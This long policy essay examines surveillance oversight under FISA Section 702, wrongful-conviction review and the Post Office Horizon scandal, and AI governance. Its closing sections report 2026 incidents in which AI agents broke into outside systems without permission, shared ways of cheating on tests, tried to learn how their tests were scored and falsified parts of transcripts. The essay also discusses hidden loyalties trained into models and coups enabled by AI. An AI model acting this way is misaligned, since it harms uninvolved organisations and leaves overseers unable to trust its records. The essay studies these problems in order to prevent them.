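Until 2024 the FBI could search messages collected from foreign targets for evidence of ordinary crimes. If agents were investigating a bookkeeper for money laundering and she had emailed a foreign target, they could search for her messages without a judge's approval. Tapping her phone would have required a long sworn application. Congress has since banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in legal cases.

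The programme is valuable. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the federal privacy watchdog, found that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained information the NSA had collected under the programme. It also describes the capture of terrorists and the disruption of cyberattacks. But most of that value comes from watching foreigners, and the dispute is mainly about searches for Americans.

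### What the auditors found

FBI staff broke the search rules on a large scale. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign connection. Staff also improperly searched for 133 people whom police had arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests, and ran more than 23,000 searches related to the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

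These cases became public in a court opinion released in 2023. Earlier opinions had described other violations. Just Security credits these disclosures to a 2015 law that requires the government to release significant FISA court rulings. The reviewers had examined only a limited set of searches, so the known violations were probably a small sample of the total.

The court mostly responded by requiring more reports. The Cato Institute complains that no official was punished, and the digital rights group EFF calls the court a rubber stamp because it kept renewing the programme. But the court has sometimes refused approval. In February 2025 it refused to approve a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking until the agencies tightened their rules on Americans' information. They did, and it approved the plan seven weeks later.

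Klein (2026), defending the programme before the Senate, said there had been no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. That claim is hard to reconcile with a case the privacy watchdog described in 2023, in which an NSA analyst searched for two people the analyst had met through an online dating service. Still, most known violations seem to have come from staff who misunderstood the rules or ignored them for convenience, and better systems can prevent many of these violations.

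The FBI changed its systems, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law. Staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, whereas older systems included it by default. Before searching for an American, they must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. A lawyer must approve any "batch" that runs many searches at once. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days, and staff who repeatedly break the rules face increasing penalties.

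### What the falling counts show

| Year, from December to November | FBI search terms for Americans | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | The FBI was introducing its own reforms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The reforms continued |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress passed the new law in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The first figure comes from FBI statistics cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the rest come from ODNI. A fall of 94% in three years is too large to be a counting artifact. Much of it probably comes from the end of searches that ran on this data by default, without staff intending it.

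The totals don't show how many Americans the FBI looked up. Searching for one person by name, passport number and eight email addresses can count as ten terms, while searching for one address a hundred times counts as only one. If a batch of 50 searches includes a single American, the FBI counts all 50.

The totals also don't show whether the searches were proper. The watchdog's staff reported that 98.5% of searches complied with the rules between April and November 2024. At that rate, about 111 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken them. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Perhaps more foreign hackers were attacking politicians, or the FBI was taking more interest in the administration's critics. The reasons that FBI staff wrote down for the searches could help an auditor tell which, but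 the public sees only the number of searches.

A lower count isn't always better, either. Officials told the watchdog that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment may also be discouraging searches. In 2025 at least 786 of the search terms were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a likely victim of a cyberattack.

The most serious problem is that the counts include only the searches the system logs. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers found an FBI filtering tool whose searches nobody was counting or tracking, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog more sympathetic to the FBI, describes the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. If an agent searches for a foreign target and then filters the results for each of 40 Americans who wrote to that target, the agent has searched for either no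 Americans or 40, depending on how lawyers define a search. The agent needs 40 written reasons and approvals only if each filter counts as a search.

The same problem came up again in a court ruling of March 17, 2026. According to a WIRED story relayed in VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), the agencies' filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the filters to comply with the rules on Americans. The court still authorised another year of surveillance.

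The government has not published the ruling. The law gives it 180 days to review such opinions for release, and that period ended on September 13. Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" but had to put the details in a classified letter. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that withholding the ruling is illegal, and the privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. Until the ruling is public, outsiders can't tell how much the filters distort the official counts.

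### An expired law that still operates

Congress postponed Section 702's April 2026 expiry, then let the law lapse on June 12, but surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The March authorisation should so last until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order, supported by probable cause, for each target.

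As of early December, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill because it would limit debate. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were among those pushing for renewal before the new Congress begins.

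The expiry date gave Congress a reason to examine the programme, but the long overlap reduced the pressure to finish. In June, two Republican committee chairs also asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A president who can replace an expired law this way has much less reason to accept limits in exchange for renewing it.

### What made the violations visible

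Auditors could identify the improper donor search because the FBI had a record of it and the analyst could be asked to justify it. A record is much less useful if the people it concerns can edit it. One solution is to give each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, its code and every later code will no longer match. An agency that sends the latest code to an outside inspector each evening can't later rewrite that day's entries without detection.

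This method can't reveal a search that the system never logged, which was the problem with the FBI's filter. The database should release messages only after it has logged the search. The log entry should also give a reason specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "this address received malware from a foreign target on May 3" rather than "national security."

Auditors need access to the underlying messages as well as the log, and they need some independence. The Justice Department audits the FBI, which is part of the department. The department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be running improper searches on a wide scale, but relied on the department's and the FBI's own reviews. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that the watchdog board was "effectively gutted" in January 2025.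 The board's 2026 report names only one member and was issued without a vote of a full board. The findings may well be right, but fewer independent people have tested them.

Published totals help Congress and the public notice changes that deserve an explanation. They don't replace whistleblowers, because officials can publish incomplete totals or hide a programme altogether. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did "not wittingly" do so. Wyden knew from secret briefings that the answer was wrong, but could not say so publicly. The public learned of the collection three months later from Edward Snowden's leak.

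Snowden also exposed foreign operations that had little to do with Americans' privacy. A safer system would let an employee take evidence to an inspector and then to Congress, and would protect the employee's job and security clearance. But an employee has little reason to use an official channel if the inspector answers to the person under suspicion.

### Language models that read intercepted messages

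The search rules were written for people who type names into a database. Suppose an analyst instead asks a language model to identify people helping a foreign group raise money. The model reads thousands of Americans' messages and returns 30 Americans' names. The analyst never typed an American's name, so a system that counts typed names would record no searches for Americans.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, examines search engines that use language models on Section 702 data. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that such use erodes the rules protecting Americans. The danger is clear, but there is little public evidence of how agencies use the models, so it is hard to say how far the rules have already eroded.

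Language models also remove a practical limit on surveillance. A government that once had to choose whom to read about could afford to have a model read everything it holds. One person working full time at 250 words a minute would need about 67 years to read ten million messages of 200 words each. Those messages contain about 2.7 billion tokens, or word fragments, which a model could process for about $2,700 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

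Agencies can obtain much of that material without interception. They can buy location records, browsing histories and other personal data from brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand it from a phone company. ARI warns that AI lets agencies analyse such data in bulk without suspecting anyone in particular. Its example is the Department of Homeland Security, which has bought tools that combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce threat assessments of foreigners. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) makes a related argument that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models against Americans.

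Existing rules cover these uses unevenly. Section 702's rules govern the messages that agencies collect under it, but not data they buy. The White House budget office's April 2025 rules require extra testing and human oversight for high-impact AI in federal agencies, but exempt national security systems. The European Union's AI Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions protect secrets, but they also remove outside scrutiny from the uses that are hardest for the public to see.

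A better rule would cover what the model does with the data. The system could log each message the model opens, count the Americans whose messages it reads, and require a written reason before it reveals a name. In the fundraising example, the analyst would have to justify 30 names, and an auditor could see that the model had read thousands of messages to find them. The count of Americans a model reads about could be enormous, so the public report should list the messages a model scanned separately from the names a person saw.

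### Models that only a company's staff can use

An AI company's staff might use an unreleased model to write code, speed up research or find flaws in other companies' software. Much of this is ordinary work, but a few executives could use a powerful model to spy on a competitor or influence an election, and customers would have no way to notice.

Release rules can miss a company's internal use of its own models. The American government's voluntary review takes place before a developer gives a model to outside partners, so a model that never leaves the company may never be reviewed. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its introductory text exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. That may leave much internal research outside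 the rules.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but an engineer outside the safety team who sees an executive misusing a model would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Because developers write the assessments, the state depends on what they choose to examine.

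The lessons from Section 702 would apply fairly well to a company. It could log who used each internal model, for what purpose, and what the model had access to, and let an outside auditor compare a random sample of the log entries with what the model did. It could publish how many staff have access and how often auditors found improper use, without revealing its research. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the access such an auditor would need, but the companies still decide much of what the evaluators can see.

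The same controls should apply to customers' records. Before opening the twelve-person firm's requests, an employee should write down a reason and get approval from someone outside the sales team. If the employee then searches for "hospital" across every customer's account, the auditor can ask why a single misuse investigation required searching all of them.

### The safeguard of many hands

Governments have long needed many people to carry out an abuse. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch about 16 million people. People had to open the letters, type the reports and make the arrests, and each of them could refuse, work slowly or tell someone.

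Officials sometimes stop an abuse that the public cannot see by refusing to take part. In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of hundreds of President Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters took it to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. Nixon could not easily audit all those people without the agency's staff.

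Needing many people to carry out a secret program can be a weak check on it, even when hundreds of people know. If 200 officials each had a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. With only three officials, it would be about 3%. But real officials don't decide independently, because they copy one another, fear the same boss and often owe their jobs to loyalty. The FBI secretly disrupted civil rights and left-wing groups for 15 years until burglars stole files from one of its Pennsylvania offices in 1971 and sent them to newspapers.

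Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could entirely remove the check that comes from people's ability to refuse orders. Leaders who now depend on soldiers and officials could replace them with AI systems that always obey. A developer could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that the rest of the government uses, or a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself. Two hundred copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so they would not provide 200 separate chances of refusal.

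How soon AI could reduce a leader's need for human cooperation depends on the job. AI can already read and sort messages, but police still have to make arrests in person, so a leader would still need some human cooperation to detain people. Surveillance is more vulnerable to abuse because software could replace many of the analysts who would otherwise see that the targets were journalists or political opponents. Even if every arresting officer were still human, they might see only a name and an official reason.

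### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes building some refusal back into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The agents would obey important laws even when the person giving instructions wants those laws broken. An agent working for a tax agency would refuse to single out the president's critics for audit, as Walters's staff might have done.

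The law generally places duties on people and organisations, not on AI systems. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe two ways to address this. Developers can train AI agents to act as if the law applied to them, or legislators can change the law so that it applies to agents. The first option needs no new legislation, but it largely leaves developers to choose which laws their agents follow.

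The main difficulty is deciding what the law requires. Kolt and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which country's law applies, which areas of law matter and how to interpret them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who sometimes have to choose between several plausible readings of a rule. Unlike a judge's ruling, an agent's decision may come without public reasons or any way to appeal it.

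Government lawyers can also officially approve conduct that a court would later reject. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and the department withdrew the central memo two years later. The FBI's filter raises a more ordinary version of the problem. An AI agent trained to accept the agency's view of what counts as a search could have used the filter without recording any searches for Americans. But an AI agent that relied on its own interpretation might block lawful work because it misunderstood a difficult statute.

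A sensible compromise would have the agent refuse only clear violations and ask for a ruling in doubtful cases. Military law similarly requires soldiers to refuse obviously illegal orders. Courts could supply binding interpretations, and developers could update agents when a court decides a new question. Some abuses would still continue, particularly where officials kept the relevant ruling secret.

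A law can also be clear and deeply unjust. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal marshals to capture people who had escaped slavery, and let the marshals order bystanders to help. An agent whose only value was following the law would have helped too. Kolt and colleagues answer that legal compliance should be a minimum, with other ethical limits on top, so that an agent could refuse some legal orders as well as illegal ones. But this again raises the question of who chooses those limits.

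Law-following agents would also replace only part of the check that people provide. The burglars who exposed the FBI's abuses broke the law, and the government charged Snowden with crimes. An agent that always obeyed the law might refuse to take part in an abuse but say nothing about it. Letting agents leak secrets on their own judgment would be dangerous, since they can be wrong and users can deceive them. Giving them a legal way to report abuse to an inspector seems much safer.

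### Whether a vendor should limit an elected government

Anthropic's refusal to drop its contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans raised a different objection, which is that voters can't remove an AI company's board as they can a government. If two or three companies sell all the best models and impose the same restriction, they can in effect set public policy. Their limits might also block a use that Congress had debated and approved.

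A government can usually buy from someone else or build its own system, though, and companies are normally free to decline work. The objection is also weaker when the limit comes from existing law, because the company is enforcing a rule that elected legislators made. Limits beyond the law are easier to defend if the company states them before the government signs the contract, and if Congress can override them with a public vote. A secret restriction built into the model would be much worse, because officials couldn't plan around it or distinguish it from a hidden loyalty to the company.

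*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper, warns that techniques for preventing harmful output can also serve censorship and manipulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion. A developer could satisfy such rules with the same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse a request for a weapon. In a country where criticising the government is illegal, an agent that follows the law could end up censoring that criticism.

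Abandoning the idea of law-following agents would not stop governments from using these methods to censor. It would be better to apply the duty only when an agent exercises state power, such as choosing whom to search, investigate or detain, and not when it answers citizens' questions. Publishing the refusal rules and letting outsiders test them would make political restrictions easier to detect. A government determined to censor could still ignore both safeguards.

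When an AI agent refuses an order, the system could send the order to a named official, who would have to sign an override or do the work personally. An inspector outside that official's chain of command would receive the order, the agent's reason and the signature within a day. An honest official could override a mistaken refusal in minutes, but an illegal order would again need a person willing to sign for it. The inspector would also have to check which model was running, because a leader could replace the agent's model with an open-weight one retrained to obey.

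## Finding mistakes and putting them right

Suppose a faulty filter mistakes the twelve-person firm's test of a hospital for a real attack, and the developer bans the firm. When the firm appeals, a second reviewer reads the same file, sees that the first reviewer followed the rules, and upholds the ban, although neither of them has checked whether the filter was right.

### What an appeal leaves out

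Criminal appeals have a similar weakness. If a jury convicts the bookkeeper because of a forged ledger, the appeal court will mostly ask whether the trial judge applied the law correctly. It works from the trial record, in which the ledger looks as genuine as it did to the jury. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that American appeals generally deal only with procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone.

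This limit makes sense because appeal judges haven't seen the witnesses, and hearing the facts a second time wouldn't necessarily produce a more accurate answer. But it means somebody else has to look for new evidence, and usually nobody does. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, in which the court hears no evidence. Few of those cases get any later review.

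### How many convictions are wrong

In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American convictions at 0.027%. The calculation divided known exonerations by all felony convictions, so every undiscovered mistake counted as a correct verdict.

Gross and colleagues looked at death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine those cases far more thoroughly than any others. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That percentage understates the rate of wrongful convictions, because many of the prisoners had only recently arrived on death row and more than a third had left it for an ordinary prison term. After prisoners left death row, their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, presumably because fewer people were working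 on their cases.

To correct for this, Gross and colleagues borrowed the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical research. It calculates the chance of an event in each period using only the people still exposed to it. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row and two are exonerated in the first decade. Half of the remaining 98 then have their sentences reduced, and one of the other 49 is exonerated in the second decade. The simple rate is three in 100, or 3%. But the chance of not being exonerated was 98/100 in the first decade and 48/49 in the second. Multiplying these gives 96%, so the estimated exoneration rate for people who stay on death row is 4%.

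With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. This is doubtful, because judges often reduce the sentence when they are unsure of a prisoner's guilt. Gross and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance of exoneration and executed prisoners had none, and the estimate rose only to 4.4%. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

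The result doesn't carry over to other crimes, since police and prosecutors may pursue weaker cases when someone has died. The Urban Institute tested surviving evidence from old sexual assault cases in Virginia and reported in 2012 that DNA excluded the convicted person, and supported exoneration, in 8% to 15% of convictions. Most of those trials predated DNA testing, so the rate today is probably lower. Nobody has a comparable estimate for fraud or theft.

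Known exonerations are a small share of wrongful convictions. HL (2026), a blogger on forensic science, quotes the National Registry of Exonerations as finding 97 for 2025 by early April 2026, the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since 2013, though the registry expects that number to grow. The registry's *April 2025 newsletter* (2025) lists 147 for 2024, and those people had lost an average of 13.5 years each. Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities* reports that innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63% of the 2024 exonerations. The count therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking for wrongful convictions, and a lower count doesn't show that courts are making fewer mistakes.

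### A public body that looks for new evidence

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body, has investigated possible wrongful convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 1997. It can obtain documents, interview witnesses and order forensic tests. The Commission's *Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026) states that applicants should normally have appealed already. If new evidence or argument creates a "real possibility" that the conviction would not stand, the Commission sends the case back to court for a decision. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,841 applications and referred 45 cases.

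Judges allowed 18 of the 27 referred appeals they heard in 2024–25, the Law Gazette reports. This two-thirds success rate may mean that the Commission is too cautious. The referral test requires it to predict what the appeal court will do, which gives it a reason to hold back cases the court would find unwelcome, even when the applicant is innocent.

Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The Criminal Cases Review Commission turned him down twice. At the time of the first refusal, it knew that tests had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing, but it did not order further testing. A charity, Appeal, obtained the evidence that helped clear him in 2023. The Commission's chair and chief executive later resigned.

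The new chair asked HMCPSI, which normally inspects the Crown Prosecution Service, to examine the Commission's work. HMCPSI's *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework* (2026) found that the recommendations in all 60 cases it examined were sound. But if 5% of the Commission's recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including no wrong ones, and 5% of last year's applications would be about 90 people. The inspectors also worked largely from the Commission's own files, so they might not have noticed if a test had never been ordered.

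HMCPSI mainly criticised the Commission for delay. Staff who wanted to be thorough often pursued irrelevant enquiries, and internal checks focused more on deadlines than on the quality of the work. The Justice Gap's *Growing backlog of cases stuck at CCRC for over two years* reports that more than a hundred cases had been under review for more than two years. Malkinson's case, by contrast, mainly needed one more round of DNA tests. Someone reviewing the security firm's ban would similarly need the power to rerun the filter on the flagged requests and to phone the hospital.

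Many countries have no such body. *European exonerations* found that dedicated review bodies had contributed to only 12 of the 144 cases it studied.

### The Post Office and its software

One of Britain's worst recent failures to correct errors began in 1999, when the Post Office started installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and their contracts generally made them cover any missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and often prosecuted. Anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, so the Post Office could act as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor while also vouching for the software.

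The law of evidence made this worse. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament dropped that rule because it seemed burdensome, and courts went back to presuming that computers work properly. The Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence that could have rebutted that presumption. When Seema Misra went on trial in 2010 over about £74,000, her lawyers wanted more of Horizon's records. The judges let the case go ahead without those records, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

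Other sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors offered to drop a theft charge. Because they pleaded guilty, there was no trial and little for an appeal court to review. Even a full trial record would have contained Horizon's figures but not the faults that produced them.

In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about bugs and not told the courts. Most of the people already convicted learned of this advice only in 2020. By then 555 claimants had paid for their own lawsuit, with help from litigation funders. In December 2019 the judge in that case ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. Ministers accepted that this would clear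 some guilty people, but reviewing every case separately would have taken years.

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The public inquiry, which heard 298 witnesses, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. It also found that Post Office staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

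By the time the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* appeared in autumn 2025, compensation payments to 9,100 people had passed £1.2 billion. The Post Office's main compensation scheme stopped taking new claims on January 31, 2026. The government consulted in early 2025 on changing how courts treat computer evidence. Criminal accountability has been slower. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the inquiry's final report could not appear before September and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

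Horizon's errors came from a shared cause, so each case was evidence about the others, but the Post Office told many callers that nobody else was having problems. If an AI developer finds that a filter bug led to the firm's ban, it should reopen every ban that relied on the same filter without waiting for those users to appeal. It also shouldn't presume that its logs are right when only its staff can inspect them.

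### Penalties for the people who break the rules

Compensation from public money does little to discourage the officials responsible. American courts try to deter police misconduct by excluding unlawfully obtained evidence. If detectives search the bookkeeper's home without a warrant and find forged invoices, prosecutors normally can't use them to prove her guilt. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to federal cases since 1914 and to the states since 1961. In 1984 it made an exception for officers who reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid, since excluding their evidence would deter very little.

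Nobody has cleanly measured the rule's effect, because the 1961 ruling left no states without it for comparison. Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers for a study published in 1987, who said they learned from lost cases and used warrants more often. Officers have an obvious reason to say this, but the greater use of warrants is believable. Some police evidently adapted by lying. Researchers at Columbia found that after the ruling, New York narcotics officers testified much more often that a suspect had dropped the drugs in plain view, which would make the seizure legal.

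The exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of trials, seems to cause few lost cases. Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that illegal searches led to the loss of between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests. But the rule does nothing for an innocent person whose home police search without finding anything. That person can sue, but the officer will hardly ever pay. Joanna Schwartz examined six years of civil rights cases against large American police departments and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs received.

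The exclusionary rule probably deters some illegal searches by officers who want a conviction, but few by officers who want to harass someone. An AI developer could copy the rule by refusing to ban a customer permanently on the basis of records that an employee opened without permission. But if those records showed an attack in progress, the developer should still stop the attack and discipline the employee separately.

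### Who found the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during training or testing in 2026. The organisations had not agreed to take part, and most could not have known that a model was responsible.

| Incident | Who found it | Who investigated | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, from May | Two outside researchers, although OpenAI already knew | The researchers, using public records | September 4, through Reuters |
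| OpenAI model in Australian government systems, June 18 | OpenAI, in mid-August | OpenAI and the Australian government | September 10, after 84 days |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both companies, and METR with Redwood Research | About ten days after the main intrusion |
| Claude models in outside systems | Anthropic, by auditing old test runs | Anthropic | July 30 to September 9 |

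Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, without knowing whose agents were involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

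OpenAI had earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. As at the Post Office, some people in the organisation had important information that did not reach the decision-makers.

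Safeguards also wrongly restricted the victim during an emergency. According to The Record, AI models' usage policies blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so its team analysed the attack with an open-weight model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but a company under attack needs that access the same day.

OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, whereas early accounts had assumed they wanted the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main motive.

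METR took no fee, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the agents' later intrusion into its research systems. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company already understood the incident it was testing against, and the next one may look different.

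OpenAI was slower to tell people about the other incidents. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits on a programmers' site that agents had used to share ways of cheating. OpenAI had known for weeks without announcing it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian intrusion while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took roughly 58 days to notice the intrusion and another 26 to tell Australia.

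OpenAI sent its notice by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency read it the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had evidence that the model saw patient records. The prime minister said the model had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still checking in September. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

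OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs, where it found its own cases. Anthropic's September assessment covered four incidents in which it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged the models' behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment. The search was commendable, although Anthropic also decided what counted as an incident.

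### Learning from an accident and paying for it

In December 1978 the crew of a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, trying to solve a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the captain was at fault and that the other crew members had not warned him forcefully enough. A court could have stopped at the first finding. The NTSB recommended training crews to speak up, and airlines around the world now do so.

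The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence but can't punish anyone. Airlines and manufacturers help with its investigations because they know the aircraft, but their lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the NTSB writes the report. Federal law keeps the report's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use many of the underlying facts. A separate programme lets pilots report their own unintentional violations in confidence and usually avoid a penalty. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

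An AI equivalent would need a legal right to enter the company and keep the records, as well as protection for employees who talk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more modest proposal, in which companies log incidents and outsiders investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings. The records would also need better protection from AI agents than flight recorders have from pilots, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Companies should therefore store the originals where agents can't change them.

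Investigating without assigning blame doesn't compensate victims or punish a company that ignored a known danger. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving people about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer. The state still has to prove its case, but it can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce documents that were outside METR's scope.

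Liability requires a duty, proof that the company broke it, and usually a link to some harm. It also encourages lawyers to tell employees to write less down. Liability and safety investigations can work together if the law protects what employees tell a safety investigator but leaves the original logs available to courts. An engineer could then explain why nobody acted on the May warning without that explanation being used in the lawsuit, and a victim could still use the logs to prove what the agents did.

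### What developers have to report

Both kinds of inquiry depend on someone learning about the incident. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds specific deadlines. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also sets deadlines. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

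| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Clock starts when | The developer learns that its model was involved | The developer discovers the incident |
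| Report goes to | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

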